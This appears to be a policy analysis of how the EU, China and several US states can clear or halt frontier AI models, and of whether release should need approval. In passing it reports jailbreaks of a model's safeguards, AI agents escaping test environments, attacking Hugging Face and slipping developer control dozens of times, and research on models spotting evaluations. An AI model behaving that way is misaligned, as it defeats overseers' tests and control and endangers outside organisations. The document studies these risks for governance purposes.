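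Staged returns have two drawbacks for a model like Fable 5. The customers chosen to go first get a head start, as in the GPT-5.6 preview, and it grows the longer the review lasts. The early users may also reveal very little. Every patient who took Tysabri added to what doctors knew about PML, because any of them could develop the infection. A bank that uses Fable 5 to check its own code has no reason to try to jailbreak it, so a month of good behaviour by 100 banks would be weak evidence about what criminals could do. To learn much from a first stage, the developer would have to include people whose job was to break the safeguards.

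## Which AI laws let a regulator stop or clear a model?

Commerce's power over Fable 5 came from export control law, but several governments have passed laws about AI itself. Of the laws covered here, as they stood in December 2026, only China's requires a company to pass a review before launching a public chatbot. The European Union can take a model off its market after launch. American states mostly require developers to publish their safety plans and report accidents, though California's governor wants them to do much more.

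| Law | Clears models before release? | Can stop them afterwards? | Disclosure and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, by restriction, withdrawal or recall | Documents for regulators; incident reports |
| China's generative AI rules | Yes, for services offered to the public | Yes, regulators can suspend a service | Public list of accepted services |
| California's SB 53 | No | No, fines only | Published safety framework; incident reports |
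| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | Framework for independent verifiers; register of auditors |
| Illinois's frontier AI law | No | No | Similar to SB 53, plus an audit |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | No, fines only | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports |
| California's November 2026 proposals (not law) | No permit proposed | Emergency shutdown orders | Licensed auditors; wider incident reports |

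### What the European Commission can do

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Providers of the most capable ones must test them, reduce "systemic risks" (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm), protect the models from theft and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to sell. From December 2027 at the earliest, the Act will require checks before sale for AI systems in some sensitive uses, such as hiring.

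The European Commission enforces the rules on models through its AI Office, and has been able to compel providers to cooperate since August 2, 2026, about seven weeks after Commerce acted against Anthropic. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model if the documents don't settle whether the provider is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. For these evaluations, the Commission can send in outside experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code (Christoph 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

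Article 93 of the EU AI Act gives the Commission the power to stop a model. The official text, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to comply with its duties. It can ask for mitigation, such as a better safeguard, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level". It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3 percent of Alphabet's turnover at more than €9 billion.

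Only the clause on mitigation mentions an evaluation, so on a literal reading the Commission must evaluate a model before asking for a new safeguard but not before asking for a recall. Judges would probably still demand strong evidence for a recall, because EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

Providers' procedural rights come from Article 94, which applies those in the EU's 2019 regulation on unsafe products. The Commission must state its exact grounds, tell the provider how to challenge the measure, and normally give it at least ten working days to respond before the measure is imposed. In an emergency the Commission can act at once, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. If the ordinary rule had applied to Commerce on June 12, it could not have imposed its controls before June 26, the day it let Mythos 5 return. Officials who believed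 the threat was urgent would surely have used the emergency exception, but they would still have had to give Anthropic their reasons.

### Binding commitments

Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision and declare that it has "no further grounds for action". Christoph compares this to EU competition law, which lets companies under investigation promise to change their behaviour and so avoid a finding that they broke the law.

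This is the closest any of these laws comes to formally accepting a safety plan. If Amazon had reported its jailbreak to the European Commission, and Anthropic had offered the Commission the same new classifier and promises it offered in Washington, the Commission could have made them legally binding and closed the case. Anthropic would have known exactly what it had to do and had a decision to show its customers, a certainty that Lutnick's June 30 letter did not provide.

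The procedure is still far from an approval regime. It starts only when the Commission is considering action, so a developer cannot simply apply for a binding decision before a launch. The Commission would be accepting only that the commitments address a particular risk, not that the model is safe, and Article 93 does not specify how much mitigation is enough.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act also sets out a less detailed procedure for commitments than the competition procedure it resembles. In competition cases, the Commission publishes a summary and invites comments before accepting commitments. It can reopen a case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its commitments or the decision rested on misleading information. Article 93 has neither rule. As adopted in 2024, the Act's list of offences that can lead to fines also doesn't expressly mention breaking a binding commitment, though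 the Commission could presumably treat the breach as an infringement or request a new measure. The first provider to negotiate such commitments would have good reason to ask for clearer terms.

### Has the Commission used these powers?

As far as the public record shows, the European Commission has used only its power to request information under the EU AI Act. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, a Saturday, which may be when the news came out. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and how providers monitor models in use. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

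The Commission did not at first name the recipients of its information requests. In October its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both companies' models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests over the summer. The AI Office wrote to the companies because it judged that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). If their formal answers are also insufficient, the Commission will have grounds for an evaluation under Article 92.

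When asked in September about OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thought it was new for the Commission to mention a recall publicly in connection with actual incidents.

Whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models is disputed. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission could evaluate models before release, but some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a position between these two. The official said the AI Office won't apply the rules during testing, but that they begin to apply if a model escapes its test environment and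 affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, a developer could keep a well-contained model away from European inspectors until its release.

The Commission also needs inspectors. It is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small. He cites a Pour Demain report that recommended at least 160 staff for this supervision by 2030.

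### China's review before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require a security assessment and a filing from any provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people, which covers almost every chatbot. In practice, the filing works as a request for permission. The provider submits its papers to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. If satisfied, that office passes them to the national administration, which decides.

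The file typically includes the company's own assessment report, its terms of service, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. For the assessment, a 2024 technical standard tells companies to test the model on at least 300 questions it should refuse, drawn from a question bank, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of them. The company must also test it on at least 300 questions it should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of those.

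American officials published no such figures for Fable 5. The second figure is especially sensible because it stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything. The first would be a weak defence against hackers. If attempts were independent, someone facing a 95 percent refusal rate would have an even chance of succeeding within about 14 tries. But the standard was mostly written for other risks. The first category it lists is content that violates "core socialist values", and much of the rest concerns discrimination, privacy and commercial misconduct, so a model could do well on these questions and still be very good at breaking into power grids.

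The rules also exempt services that are not offered to the public in mainland China. A product like Mythos 5, supplied only to selected organisations, might therefore not need the review that a product like Fable 5 would have to pass. This exemption makes much more sense if the regulator is mainly worried about what the public reads than if it is worried about cyberattacks.

The Cyberspace Administration publishes the names of accepted services with their providers and filing numbers, and had accepted 302 by the end of 2024. It does not publish the assessments, its reasons or a list of the services it turned down. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the review. China's system has a legal basis, a defined application and a standard that developers can read beforehand, but outsiders can't see how officials apply that standard.

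### American states: publish the plan and follow it

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* reports a worry that companies will try to stay just below these thresholds.

According to a California State Assembly bill analysis, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports requiring disclosure rather than approval before release. From 2027 the state will publish anonymised summaries of the incident reports, so the public may eventually learn more about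 what goes wrong than it has from the federal review.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law is too weak, because a developer that discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already in use has no duty to reduce it. The statute alone imposes no such duty, but a developer that promises in its framework to reduce such risks must keep the promise or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the attorney general can seek in court. If Anthropic wrote its June promises about jailbreaks into its framework, for example, it could be penalized in California for breaking them.

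The weakness of this method is that developers choose their own promises. A company is harder to catch breaking a vague framework than a commitment to specific tests. The maximum penalty is also small for a business of this size. By comparison, even the smallest developer covered by the main duties could face an EU fine of €15 million.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the aim as collecting evidence about AI risks to improve later laws. Companies design their own safety practices and public bodies check their claims, though the checking is less developed. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations to verify the safety of AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that he has ordered agencies to implement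 both faster.

New York and Illinois have followed California's approach, and Illinois adds an audit requirement. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The version that the legislature first passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the removal of that ban. No official would have applied the ban before release, so each developer would have had to judge its own model and perhaps defend that judgement in court later.

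### California's proposed shutdown power

After the summer's escapes, Newsom asked a group of experts for stronger rules. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that the state be able to halt a model immediately if there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* lists the limits on this power:

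- Officials must use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat.
- The developer can go to court and ask for a temporary injunction, though the order stays in force until a judge intervenes.
- Officials must cancel the order once the imminent danger has passed.
- The state's emergency office must then investigate and update its safety guidance.

Amazon's finding fell short of an imminent catastrophe, so Fable 5 would probably have stayed online under this test unless officials had far worse evidence than they have made public. The rule for cancelling an order is at least as useful as the rule for imposing one. In June, Anthropic had to work out what would satisfy several agencies. Under California's proposal, a developer could instead argue to a judge that the danger was over.

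Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* notes that the report's writers concede a shutdown order would be hard to carry out on a model already running on independent outside servers. The power would therefore work best on companies like Anthropic, which had already shown it could switch off a model within hours.

The experts also want the state to set baseline standards and license independent auditors to test models against them throughout training and use. Auditors would give regulators their unredacted findings. Developers now choose and pay their auditors, and a METR staff member told state senators that these auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers. The experts suggest that officials might assign auditors instead, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic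 releases*. They do not appear to propose a permit for each release, but an auditor's verdict could come to work like one if the law required models to meet the standards before deployment.

None of this is law. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom had bills drafted and wanted them passed within 30 days, before he left office. The legislative expert Chris Micheli thought that unlikely because the new legislature would meet briefly on December 7 and then break until January 4, the day the next governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office (KALW, *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*, 2026). Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Bills in Congress would create federal powers, but none has passed.

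### The suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used existing powers to sue OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack, which he called "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

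He relied on general laws, as Commerce had in June. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, one for public nuisance and one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. SB 53 may have been a poor fit. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the law sets a high threshold for the incidents developers must report, and Newsom had asked for recommendations on extending it to losses of control like these.

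Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

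A lawsuit gives OpenAI much of what Anthropic lacked in June, including written allegations, an independent judge and a right of appeal. But it is slow and comes after the harm, and no court has yet ruled on the claims. The state has also asked for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total would be far larger if the court counted every user whom the company allegedly misled, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably affect the company more than either penalty.

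## Should frontier models need formal approval before release?

A government order deprived Anthropic of its best public model for 19 days. The company objected to the procedure, but it still wants Congress to give officials the power to block models. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as saying in June that this power should be part of a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

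### What Anthropic wants from Congress

Until this year, Anthropic had mostly asked for disclosure laws such as California's SB 53. In June, Amodei warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving far faster than political institutions. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he called for qualified outsiders to test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could hasten the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or pull it from the market.

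On November 30 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for a federal law:

1. Developers assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test every frontier model.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
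4. Developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve later ones.
5. An agency slows the advance of capabilities by setting safety requirements that models must meet once they pass certain thresholds.

Under Amodei's second principle, the government could block both public releases and internal use. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes his condition that such decisions follow "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

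Anthropic has begun to apply some of this to itself. It now waits 14 days after training a model before letting that model do research on future models, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei suggests for the law. He says he doesn't trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because a single company that didn't comply could endanger the public.

### Approval or a power to block?

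A law that lets officials block a model is weaker than one that requires their approval, because it allows the developer to release the model if officials haven't responded by the deadline. If approval were required, the developer would have to keep waiting, as drug companies do.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework in which CAISI would have to test models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. Such a requirement is effective only if CAISI has enough staff and tools to finish testing on time. If five developers each released four covered models a year, and one team needed 30 days to review each model, the team could finish about 12 of the 20 reviews. The other eight models would be released unexamined or only partly examined.

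Amodei's second principle seems to describe a power to block. His fifth is closer to formal approval, since a model above a threshold could not go ahead until its developer met the requirements. The draft bill Anthropic has shared with members of Congress is milder than either, because the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge to halt a model.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems. A developer that released a system without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The bill makes release conditional on taking part in the programme, which is easier to prove than safety. A discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would set out security testing and assessment frameworks for frontier models, according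 to the Congressional Research Service. The service also mentions H.R. 6356, which would require evaluation before deployment but mainly concerns discrimination by algorithms and would do little about hacking.

Democrats take control of both houses in January and have promised comprehensive legislation. Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia, told Stanton that the administration would veto anything Congress passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might now be willing to work with Democrats on safety.

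### Is case-by-case review good enough for now?

OpenAI had objected to the GPT-5.6 process becoming permanent, and by September 9 it was pushing for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Both companies that had been through the government's improvised reviews therefore wanted Congress to legislate.

In *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that temporary measures might last because officials make hurried decisions about security and often only partly reverse them, so some of the new control remains each time. Intelligence agencies or political appointees could end up deciding who gets frontier AI. Anthropic's continued consultation with officials about Mythos 5 after the licence requirement had ended is a fair example of control outlasting a temporary measure.

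There is a respectable argument for waiting, however. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell considered an FDA-style regime for AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run a minimum set of experiments and the government grants permission based at least partly on the results. They think copying the FDA's system directly would suit frontier AI badly, because it is hard to define the product or estimate the probability of harms nobody has seen. Harm can also spread well beyond the user, and many companies may help build and supply a model. Carpenter and Ezell suggest first learning from other kinds of AI regulation and from better tests.

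Anderljung and colleagues had argued for moving sooner in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They pointed out that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is deployed, and that its abilities can spread to people who never agreed to any rules. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement powers that might include licences. Several of them worked at AI companies, which will make some readers more suspicious about who benefits from licensing.

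Events since then have supported both papers. Models acquired serious hacking abilities, and officials struggled to say what they were testing for. But the argument for learning first holds only if regulators and researchers can see the results, so a law could usefully require publication even before Congress is ready to require approval.

### Would approval protect the big companies?

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the administration's formal position is that review should remain voluntary, and that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call for a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins". Conservative critics argue that binding rules would help Amodei's company. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can afford compliance more easily than newcomers and have more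 influence over the standards. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicts that the costs would drive young competitors out of business.

Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) criticizes the compute threshold in Anthropic's sample legislation, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^25 operations. Today's leading models use about 10^27, so a model trained with a hundredth of that compute could fall under rules supposedly written for the leaders.

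The compute threshold is too low on its own, but the framework Anthropic published in June covers only developers that also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A company that meets either condition can afford a compliance department. If Congress kept the compute threshold and dropped the other conditions, the critics would be right, so small developers have reason to watch that part of any bill closely.

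Critics also tend to compare formal approval with no regulation, though the US government already held back two developers' models in June. Anthropic could send a co-founder to Washington for the weekend, and OpenAI could keep technical staff there to answer questions. A start-up with 30 employees would have had trouble doing either. Published rules cost money to follow, but a small company can find out what they require without White House contacts.

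Other critics think Amodei's proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei replies that even a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build such systems first and because he believes developers can build AI safely. The first reason would be much weaker if every country joined a verifiable pause, and the critics dispute the second.

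### Can a test predict harm?

Approval depends on tests that help predict what will happen after release. Drug trials do this imperfectly, but a patient's liver doesn't behave differently because it is in a trial, whereas a language model might. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect sorting, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. A model that recognises a test could act more cautiously than it would with a customer, though the experiment doesn't show that these models did so.

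This problem is worse for some dangers than others. To find out whether people can misuse a model, evaluators can attack its safeguards themselves, without relying on the model to behave well. But they can only judge whether it would escape its developer's control by predicting what it would do when it detects no monitoring.

The Blaze raises the opposite worry, that regulators will see dangers that never arrive. In 2019, when Amodei was its research director, OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. GPT-2 looks harmless now, and an approval agency might have delayed it for months. But people were then guessing at what others might do with machine-written text, while evaluators can now watch a model find a vulnerability and write working code to exploit it. The GPT-2 episode is a good reason to require that kind of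 evidence, but it does much less to justify ignoring the evidence when evaluators find it.

A regulator could make its task easier by asking whether a model's safeguards against misuse are good enough, which is a narrower question than whether the model is safe. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer might show that they are. The developer pays skilled testers to get past the safeguards and measures how much effort they need. It then estimates how many would-be attackers that effort would deter and how much harm the rest could do, and updates these estimates as new attacks appear.

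This would have replaced the "over 99%" for Fable 5 with something closer to "a skilled team needs three weeks". Officials and Anthropic could still have argued over the estimates, since nobody knows how many attackers there are or how patient they would be, but they would at least have been arguing about the same quantities.

thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that more testing will achieve much by itself. The blogger's objection is that the major developers already test their models and use outside testers, but nothing in particular has to happen when a model does badly. A law would have to say which results stop a release. Otherwise it would mostly require companies to continue what they are doing.

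### Models that change, and models that never come out

An aircraft design changes little after certification, and the manufacturer needs permission for major changes. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers within weeks of the model's return. If every such change needed a new approval, the company might leave a known flaw unfixed while it waited for a decision. But if no changes needed approval, the company could pass the test with strict safeguards and loosen them afterwards.

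The FDA has a workable way to handle changes to medical devices that contain AI. Since late 2022, a manufacturer has been able to ask the agency to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, and then make changes that follow the plan without applying again. A model developer could likewise get advance permission to tighten a classifier at any time, and to relax it only if it repeated specified tests and sent in the results.

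In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested the larger change of regulating mainly the company rather than each model. The rules would identify companies by something like their spending on AI research. This avoids arguments about whether an update is a new model. Unlike approval before release, it also covers models that a company uses internally, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

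One weakness of supervising companies is that a well-run company can still release a bad model. Supervision can be combined fairly easily with approval of individual models. Inspectors could supervise the largest developers continuously, and only a model that crosses a published threshold would need separate approval.

### What about open and foreign models?

A strict American approval process could push customers towards Chinese models that the US government has not examined and cannot recall once their weights are online. Hot Air reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in November, is only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra on one index, and that Chinese open-weight models can be up to 30 times cheaper than American ones.

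According to Quartz (2026), Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed and wherever they come from, with exemptions for less capable ones from start-ups and universities. An American law could forbid cloud companies from hosting an untested foreign model and businesses from selling products built on it. Most companies would obey, but criminals, the users the safeguards are meant to stop, would download the model anyway.

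That limits what approval can achieve, but a delay still has some value. If an open model with the same hacking ability arrives six months after a closed one, the closed model's safeguards have kept that ability from most criminals for six months, and defenders can use the time to repair software. If the gap is two weeks, a 30-day review takes more time than it gains. A general capability index can't show how long the gap in hacking ability is, because two models with similar overall scores may differ a lot at hacking.

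Anthropic's June framework pairs its rules for developers with public investment to make cyberattacks and biological attacks harder to carry out and easier to recover from. Because these defenses apply wherever the dangerous capability comes from, the investment is the more useful part of the framework against a foreign model. It would be worth funding even if Congress never passed an approval law.

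### Slow regulators and dependent ones

Delaying a model's release for approval hurts defenders as well as attackers. A hospital's security team can't use a new model to find vulnerabilities in its systems while the regulator is still reviewing it, and attackers may already have something nearly as good. Giving selected defenders early access reduces this harm, but someone has to choose them. Published criteria and an application process would be fairer than a private list, and an agency could draft both quickly.

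Expertise is harder to supply. Good evaluators can earn far more at the companies they would evaluate, and those companies own the computers that run the largest tests. Amodei would let the government license private testers to fill the gap. The American Conservative objects that some private testers have ties to Anthropic. It reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. METR, another evaluator, says it takes no money from AI companies, but the magazine reports that it gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic.

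Indirect ties of that kind don't mean METR's findings are wrong, and banning everyone with a connection to the industry would leave very few competent testers. Large direct payments from developers to testers are a more obvious problem. The government could collect a fee from all frontier developers and assign the testers itself, so that testers wouldn't risk their next contract by reporting bad news. This would reduce the conflict of interest but not eliminate it. The FDA takes fees from the companies it reviews, and critics have long worried that this makes it too friendly to them.

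Access to company information is as important as money. Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from short audits of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. An approval based on the lowest level should carry much less weight than one based on the highest. Companies that admit evaluators voluntarily may also withhold information. According to thezvi, Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators access, but not to everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. A regulator with a legal right to the information would be in a stronger position than an evaluator who relies on the company's permission.

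### The June case under an approval law

Suppose Congress had passed the following law before 2026. The law is hypothetical and simpler than any real statute would be.

- **Trigger:** A model needs approval for general release if it scores above a published level on a government hacking test whose tasks are secret.
- **Clock:** The agency has 30 days to decide. If it is late, the developer may supply customers whose identity it has checked, but not the general public.
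- **Emergencies:** The agency can suspend public access to an approved model at once for 14 days, and can renew the suspension once if it makes new findings.
- **Reasons:** The developer gets written reasons within 48 hours of a suspension, with all the unclassified evidence. The agency publishes a version without details that would help attackers.
- **Appeal:** Three judges with security clearances and their own technical staff rule within seven days.

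To launch Fable 5 on June 9, Anthropic would have had to apply for approval by May 10. The agency would probably have granted it, since Commerce's own testing reportedly found no significant concerns. Another month of paperwork is unlikely to have uncovered Amazon's technique, so requiring approval would probably not have prevented the incident.

| Date | What happened | Under the invented law |
|---|---|---|
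| June 9 | Both models launch | Fable 5 launches with a written approval |
| June 12 | Both models go offline for everyone | The agency may suspend public access to Fable 5; checked customers keep it |
| June 14 | Anthropic's technical staff are in Washington | Anthropic has written reasons |
| June 22 | Controls still in force | The judges rule, if Anthropic appealed on June 15 |
| June 26 | Listed US organisations may use Mythos 5 | The suspension ends unless the agency renews it |
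| July 1 | Fable 5 returns | Fable 5 is back, unless the agency renewed the suspension |
| July 10 | Fable 5 has been back for nine days | A renewed suspension ends |

The largest change would have come on June 12, when business customers such as Legion LegalTech, including its developers in Canada, could have kept working because access would have depended on identity rather than nationality. Anthropic's foreign employees could also have helped with the repair. Mythos 5 would probably have stayed online too. The Amazon report was about a way past Fable 5's safeguards, so the agency would have needed another reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, from partners it already knew about.

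By June 14, Anthropic would also have known whether officials were worried about Amazon's technique, a China-linked customer, or both. The judges could have seen any secret evidence that the company could not.

The public might not have got Fable 5 back much sooner under a formal process. The model would have returned nine days earlier than it did if an appeal had succeeded, and five days earlier if the suspension had expired. If the suspension had been renewed, the model could have returned nine days later than it did. The informal talks were quick, and officials often treat a legal deadline as their target date.

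The law also would not have settled how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic and the officials would have repeated their June arguments, and the judges' technical staff would have had a week to test them, enough to reproduce a known jailbreak but perhaps not to find out how far it reaches. The judges might have deferred to the agency, as judges often do on security matters, but they would have had to explain their decision, and other developers could have read their explanation.

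After the return, Anthropic's promises would have become conditions of its approval, with deadlines and penalties. Lutnick could still have restored the export controls, because the invented law doesn't take that power away. To prevent that, Congress would have to specify that the new procedure was the only way to stop a model over the safety of its public release. Otherwise, officials could avoid the 48-hour deadline by sending another private letter.
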